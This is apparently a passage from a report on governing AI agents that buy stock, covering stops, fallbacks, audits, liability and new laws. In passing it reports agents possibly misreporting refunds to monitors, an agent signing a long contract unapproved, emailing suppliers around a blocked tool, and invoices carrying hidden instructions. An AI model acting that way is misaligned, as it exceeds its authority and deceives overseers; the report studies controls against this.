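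Andon Labs had AI agents monitor its vending agents. To save money, it had the monitors read short, overlapping stretches of messages, and they often could not tell whether an agent was telling the truth. A separate model periodically read longer histories. Such monitoring is a reasonable way to find obviously harmful messages when there is too much text for people to read, but checking whether an agent really sent a refund still requires the bank's records.

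An automatic stop blocks new commitments when the system reaches a limit or an alert goes unanswered. It should leave the firm able to receive and pay for what it has already ordered, or it will create a second problem, with suppliers. Every order also has to pass through the stop. Blocking the system's purchasing tool won't prevent new orders if the system can still email suppliers.

Firms should test the stop regularly, as FINRA recommends for brokers. Only someone whose performance scores don't suffer during a stop should be able to restart the system, because people may act to protect their scores, as Target Canada's analysts did when they switched off reordering to improve their in-stock scores. A stop triggered by mistake can leave shelves empty, and staff will tolerate it only if they can run the business without the system.

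### Running the business by hand

A fallback for a small shop might fit in a folder. It needs the 50 most important products, their usual order quantities, the suppliers' telephone numbers, and recent copies of the stock record and the open orders. Staff should keep it on paper or somewhere the system can't reach. They could order the same quantities they sold last week. At the British retailer with four forecasters, this method was more accurate than the software.

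An even simpler fallback would have been enough for PocketOS's customers. With a list of the next day's bookings printed every evening, the rental desks could have handed over most of the cars on Saturday morning.

Rehearsing the fallback is the most expensive part of maintaining it. If the shop turns the software off for one day every three months, it will have four days a year of slower work and probably worse orders. The first rehearsal is likely to reveal an out-of-date telephone number or a supplier that no longer takes orders by phone. Rehearsals also let newer staff practise ordering, which they wouldn't otherwise do because the software handles it. A fallback can still fail if it covers only the first day, because stock records become less accurate the longer people sell without updating them.

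### Expanding in stages

A firm can start with a system that only recommends orders, then let it place orders itself for a few cheap products and expand from there. The firm has to decide how long to wait between stages. If a proportion *p* of orders contains a serious mistake, the chance of seeing no serious mistakes in *n* orders is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300 orders without a serious mistake, the manager can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%. At 40 orders a day, a 1% rate would mean one every two or three days. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or one every 25 days, she needs about 3,000 clean orders, which take 75 days. She also has to check those orders properly, because an undetected mistake would be counted as a clean order.

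The calculation assumes that future orders resemble past ones. A new model, a new type of product or the Christmas season can make the earlier record much less useful. Raising the daily cap gradually, perhaps from $200 to $500 and then $2,000, limits losses from mistakes while the manager is still learning how common they are.

Target Canada and Knight both used staged rollouts, but Target left no time to act on what it learned from its test shops, and nobody at Knight checked the servers. A staged rollout helps only if the firm can delay the next stage when results are bad, and that delay is its main drawback.

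### What each control would have changed

With hindsight, it is possible to match each control to a case where it would probably have helped:

| Control | Case | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum selling price | Project Vend | The checkout refuses to sell tungsten cubes below cost |
| Exposure limit that counts contracts | Zillow | New offers stop before the company owes for 8,200 more homes |
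| Data check before reordering | Target Canada | Someone opens a box and finds 12 shirts instead of 24 |
| Separation of duties | Post Office | An outsider investigates a shortfall before the Post Office collects it |
| Independent reconciliation | Ackoff's inventory case | A stockroom count shows parts above their stated maximum |
| Human approval | Andon Café | Someone reviews the three-year electricity contract before Mona signs |
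| Alert with a named owner | Knight Capital | One person has to deal with the "Power Peg disabled" emails |
| Automatic stop | Knight Capital | The router stops trading within the first minute |
| Rehearsed fallback | PocketOS | Rental desks work from a printed list of bookings |
| Staged roll-out | Target Canada | The next 21 shops wait until the test shops work |

Of the three controls, the automatic stop at Knight is the most likely to have worked, because nobody would have had to make a judgment that morning. Zillow's managers were trying to buy more homes and might have raised an exposure limit when they reached it. The Post Office had the least reason to adopt its control, since it received the money from false shortfalls.

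### How many firms have these controls

Little good evidence exists on how many firms have these controls, and surveys of firms may overstate the number. Most companies in Fildes and Goodwin's survey claimed to record why they adjusted forecasts, but the companies the researchers observed did not do so effectively. Knight's compliance staff likewise believed that the firm met the market access rule.

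Official inspections are better evidence, though they cover few industries. FINRA's examiners still find American brokers without the reasonable limits that the law requires, but their lists of failings do not show what share of brokers have them.

Field measurements can show whether controls work. DeHoratius and Raman, for example, found many wrong stock records at one retailer, which suggests that its checks and counts were missing mistakes. Researchers surveying firms that use AI agents could usefully ask each firm for the dates when it last tested its automatic stop and last restored a backup, and ask to see the logs.

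## Who answers for the system: directors, auditors and the law

A program has no money and nobody can sue it, so if a shop's program orders 3,000 tins of paint by mistake, the supplier bills the shop. The law on this is fairly settled, and most of it predates AI agents. Whether any particular person at the shop will be held responsible for the order is much less certain.

### Contracts that nobody read

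Nearly every American state has adopted some version of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for business done by computer. Minnesota's *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) is typical. It allows two firms' "electronic agents" to make a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also make a contract with a firm's program, as customers do when they order from a website.

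An electronic agent in this sense is any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so the term covers both a 1990s ordering program and an AI agent like Luna. A firm's private instructions to the agent have little effect on a supplier's rights. If a shop owner tells an AI agent never to spend more than $500 and it orders $900 of paint, a supplier who has never seen the instruction can probably hold the shop to the order.

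The model law also covers mistakes, but it mainly protects people who use a firm's software. A customer who types 11 instead of 1 can cancel if the website gave her no chance to correct the error, provided she reports it promptly and returns the goods unused. A firm whose own program makes the mistake has to rely on ordinary contract law, under which American courts may release it from the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. A customer who buys a MacBook for $5 has reason to suspect one, but a paint supplier may see nothing wrong with an order for 500 boxes.

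Deciding what the other side knew is harder when both sides are programs. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange let one trading program sell at about 250 times the market price. The court held that the exchange broke its contract with the seller by reversing the trades. Because the program followed fixed rules, the majority considered what its programmer had known, and found that he had not known of any mistake by the buyers. That test would be difficult to apply to a language model, because no programmer chooses its prices.

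### The airline and its chatbot

A firm may also have to pay when its software gives a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

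In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what the flights cost and the reduced fare, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

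The tribunal found for Moffatt because Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of its chatbot's information, and it did not treat the chatbot's answer as a binding promise. A firm that could show reasonable care might therefore defeat a similar claim. The case offers little guidance on how much care is reasonable for a language model, because Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used.

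Business Law Today points out that the ruling did not come from a court, and small-claims decisions carry little weight elsewhere. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and the result is more persuasive because the tribunal did not need a new theory of AI to reach it.

### When directors can be liable

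If a company loses a lot of money through its software, the shareholders may want the directors to pay it back. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must be human, so these companies cannot solve the problem by putting an AI agent on the board.

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, which the state's Court of Chancery set out in *Caremark* (1996). In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In either case, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for it. The judge in *Caremark* thought a claim for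 breach of this duty was possibly the hardest kind of company-law claim to win.

Directors' duty of oversight mainly covers illegal or dangerous conduct. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had breached this duty by failing to protect the bank from losses on subprime mortgages, because those losses came from business risk. Paying too much for thousands of houses, as Zillow did, would probably count as business risk too.

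In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, although food safety was the most important legal risk the company faced.

Delegating a decision to software is therefore not a breach in itself. A retailer's board could let a program order all its stock, lose a great deal of money and still have met the duty. A food company's board would be at greater risk of liability if it let an AI agent manage safety inspections and never asked for a report on them, or ignored several reports of missed inspections. Knight Capital's directors would have been hard to hold liable. Knight broke the market access rule, but it had controls, reviews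 and a signed certificate, so the directors had not completely failed to set up a system.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Lawmakers wrote this protection with human advisers in mind. A board that accepts an AI agent's summary of its own performance may be less protected than one that asks the chief financial officer to check the summary.

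### What American companies must certify

Securities law puts more direct pressure on senior managers. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act requires listed companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and forbids anyone from knowingly getting around a company's accounting controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. Management must also assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor must give its own opinion on those controls.

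A company can meet these requirements while making terrible purchases. If an agent buys 6,000 napkins and the books show 6,000 napkins at their actual cost, the books are accurate. An unrecorded obligation would be a problem, for example if an agent agreed by email to a $16,200 lease on a coffee machine and nobody entered it in the books.

Management must report its controls as ineffective if there is a reasonable possibility that they would miss an error big enough to matter to investors (a "material misstatement"). One unrecorded coffee-machine lease would not be material at a large company. But if the company ran the same agent in 5,000 shops, and each copy accepted the same offer, it would owe $81 million missing from its accounts.

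Most companies base the yearly assessment on COSO's internal control framework, last revised in 2013. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes COSO's February 2026 guidance as building on that framework. The guidance is voluntary, but a company that uses the framework and ignores the guidance should expect its auditor to ask why.

According to COSO, a firm needs strong evidence that an AI system is reliable only if management relies on it. Suppose a system matches accounting entries to their supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries after looking only at the system's output, management is relying on it. If she repeats the matching herself for all the entries or a sample, and records what she found, management is not relying on it. The firm then doesn't have to prove that the system is reliable, but it gives up some of the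 savings from using AI.

### How an auditor tests an automated control

Suppose a payment program is meant to block any invoice that exceeds the purchase order by more than 5%. An auditor who needs to know whether it did so all year has three main jobs:

- **Re-performance.** The auditor runs sample transactions through the check. Against an order for $1,000, the program should pay an invoice for $1,040 and block one for $1,060. For a fixed program, one test of each kind of case is good evidence.
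- **Program changes.** The auditor compares the log of changes with the approvals, and checks that whoever wrote a change did not also install it. Under the PCAOB's standards, an auditor can carry a test result forward from an earlier year if the program has not changed and the controls over changes are sound.
- **Access.** The auditor finds out who could alter the 5% limit or the purchase orders. If a buyer can raise the limit to 50% on Monday and restore it on Tuesday, a test on Wednesday will find nothing wrong.

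Suppose the firm replaces the program with an AI agent that reads each invoice and decides whether to pay it. Testing each kind of case once then shows very little, because an agent that wrongly pays 5% of bad invoices will pass a single test 95% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for a run of clean orders, the auditor would need 59 tests without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

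Running one bad invoice 59 times would not be enough, because it would show how much the agent's answers vary for that invoice but not how well the agent handles other kinds. COSO describes a legal team whose AI tool found termination clauses accurately in clean PDFs but did much worse with scanned faxes, a weakness an auditor would have missed by sampling only clean files.

Changes are also harder to track, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, the documents it can look up and someone else's model. COSO advises firms to control changes to all of these as strictly as changes to other software. In its example, a supplier's update made the legal team's tool worse at reading scanned text. The team restored the old version within 24 hours of discovering the problem, but it relied on a quarterly check to find it, so the tool could have been wrong for up to three months.

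An auditor can no longer rely on a list of people with passwords to identify everyone who can affect the result, because anyone who can send the agent an invoice might hide instructions in it.

COSO wants firms to keep the prompts, outputs, settings and model version so that an auditor can investigate later. If the firm also keeps the agent's written reasoning, the auditor can't fully rely on it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did.

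COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change for these systems, from pass or fail to acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leaks and other measures. This is sensible for sorting expense claims, but an acceptable average error rate can still allow a very large error. If a firm pays 20,000 invoices a year averaging $500, and its agent wrongly pays one in 1,000, the expected cost is $10,000. The error rate would be the same if one of those 20 invoices were for $3 million.

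The firm can often avoid the difficulty by putting a fixed check after the agent. For example, the agent reads the invoice, and an ordinary program compares the total with the purchase order and blocks the payment if they differ by more than 5%. The auditor can test that program in the usual way. Someone still has to check that the agent read the total correctly, but that is a much narrower question than whether the agent has good judgment.

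### The new British declaration

Britain relies more on the board's own statement. Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2026. It requires the board to declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and to describe any that were not. PwC's *Provision 29* explains that companies must comply with the Code's provisions or explain why they have not.

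The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* expects the first declarations in 2027. The declarations are broader than the American reports because they cover operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. A British retailer's cap on automated orders could be a material control in its own right, whereas in an American report it would matter only as far as it affected the accounts.

The FRC believes that most companies have identified between 30 and 50 material controls, but it does not expect them to publish the list or their tests in the annual report. According to the FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026), the auditor must read the declaration and consider whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything learned in the audit, but does not have to test the controls. The board can choose to pay for an outside check.

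The balance sheet date also affects which failures a board is expected to report. Suppose an ordering agent overspends by £3 million in March because its exposure limit does not work, and the company repairs the limit in November. If the financial year ends in December, the FRC does not expect the board to report the failure unless it had become public. This gives companies a good reason to finish repairs before the year ends, but investors will not find out how often the limits failed.

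### Laws written for AI

AI-specific laws mostly protect people from automated decisions about them, so they apply more to how a shop treats its staff than to how it manages its stock. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, which includes software that selects job applicants, helps decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitors workers' performance. The list does not include ordering stock, trading shares or buying houses. A plain reorder rule that people wrote by hand probably does not count as an AI system under the Act.

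The list of high-risk uses therefore doesn't cover Mona's order for 6,000 napkins in Stockholm, but it would cover using Mona to choose between applicants for a barista's job. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee such a system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers about it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had come into force and delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

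California has gone further on dismissal with SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) calls it the first such law in the United States. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated systems. HR Dive quotes his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even for innocuous tools.

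The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result. The employer must then give the worker written notice and, on request, a description of the worker's own data that the system used. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it.

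Once somebody shows in a lawsuit that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is a strong provision because workers can rarely see how a manager reached a decision. The civil penalty is weaker, at $500 per violation, or about 22 hours' pay at $23 an hour, though courts can also award punitive damages in some cases. The dismissal at Andon Market might well have complied with the rules, since people reviewed Luna's recommendation and the lateness was easy to confirm.

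The human check has a gap, because the reviewer can corroborate a result with the same data the system used to produce it. Suppose a faulty till program reports that a clerk's drawer is $400 short, and an automated system recommends dismissing her. A manager who checks the till program's records will find the $400 shortfall there too, just as Horizon's false shortfalls appeared in its own records. A stricter law would require evidence from another source, such as the cash count or the customer's receipt.

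### Singapore's advice on AI agents

Singapore's framework covers the kind of purchasing that the European and Californian laws leave out. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and IMDA published an expanded version in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary but that firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

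In one of IMDA's examples, an agent makes up a stock figure, and later orders are far too large or too small as a result. Its advice on human approval largely matches the controls already described, but IMDA adds that an agent should generally have no more authority than the person it acts for.

IMDA also describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted requests to its own IT support desk. An agent handles the 60% that are minor and reversible, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. Dayos does not use the agent for the riskiest 10%.

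IMDA suggests checking whether approval has become a formality by measuring how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take over each one. Response time is the more useful measure, because a low rejection rate may simply mean the agent is good, while a manager who approves 400 orders in ten minutes can't have read them. A firm could learn more by secretly adding 20 bad orders to the queue, blocked from reaching suppliers, and counting how many the manager stops.

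The rules that bind firms and the advice they can ignore cover quite different things:

| Measure | Status | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electronic-contract laws | Binding | Contracts made by software | Now |
| Delaware duty of oversight | Binding | Directors' bad-faith failures to oversee the company | Now |
| US accounting and control rules | Binding on listed companies | Accurate books and financial-reporting controls | Now |
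| COSO's AI guidance | Voluntary | Controls over generative AI | Published February 2026 |
| UK Provision 29 | Comply or explain | Board's declaration on material controls | Periods from 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 947 | Binding | Discipline and dismissal | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Binding | Hiring, dismissal and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary | AI agents of all kinds, including those that buy | Published January 2026 |

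No binding measure in the table requires an ordinary shop to put a spending limit on its AI agent. The market access rule requires similar limits for stockbrokers, but a shop's only incentive to set one is that it may have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

### Whether paying is the same as answering

Dan Davies, a British writer and former financial analyst, argues in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) that organisations often arrange their decisions so that nobody is answerable for them, which he calls an "accountability sink". For example, a passenger whose flight has been cancelled complains to a clerk who can only apply the airline's policy, so her complaint doesn't reach anyone who could change it. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

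He does not think this requires a conspiracy. Managers use rules to make decisions because there are too many to make one by one, and often because they want to avoid blame. Software suits both purposes. The helpline staff who took subpostmasters' calls could not alter Horizon's figures, and the people who demanded the money could say they were acting on what the system showed.

One argument against new rules is that existing liability already gives firms enough reason to be careful. Air Canada could not escape liability by blaming its chatbot, and the shop has to pay for its paint. A firm that bears the full cost of its software's mistakes should be willing to spend up to that amount to prevent them, and it knows its own business better than a legislature does. New rules would also add costs for the many firms whose ordering software works well.

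That argument is strong when a mistake costs the firm itself money or harms someone who can easily sue. A supplier will pursue an unpaid invoice, and most firms will fix a program that keeps ordering too much. Even then, a firm can respond only to risks it knows about. Knight had more than $460 million of its own money at stake and still did not install a stop.

Liability is much less effective when the losses are small and spread among many people. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose C$650 each, or C$650,000 in total, and the firm could prevent this for C$50,000. If only 20 customers bring a claim, the firm pays at most C$13,000, so fixing the chatbot would cost it more than losing every case. Liability is least effective when the victims can't get the evidence, as the subpostmasters couldn't, and English courts made the evidence harder to get by presuming that computers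 work properly.

The company, rather than the people who made the decision, also usually pays. Zillow and its insurers will pay its settlement, so its present shareholders bear much of the cost. The settlement compensates investors but doesn't identify who could have stopped the purchases.

The two views therefore partly address different questions. Liability law decides who pays, while Davies asks whether anyone who hears about a mistake has the power to correct it. A firm can satisfy the law and still fail his test, as Air Canada nearly did. In February 2023 one of its employees admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so the airline could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still had to go to a tribunal for the money.

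COSO's guidance recommends giving each AI system a named owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for its results. Without that authority, the owner can't be accountable. If a firm names a junior buyer as owner but lets only the head of technology switch the system off, the buyer can be blamed for results they have no power to prevent. An auditor could check whether the owner has this authority by asking them to stop the system during the visit.
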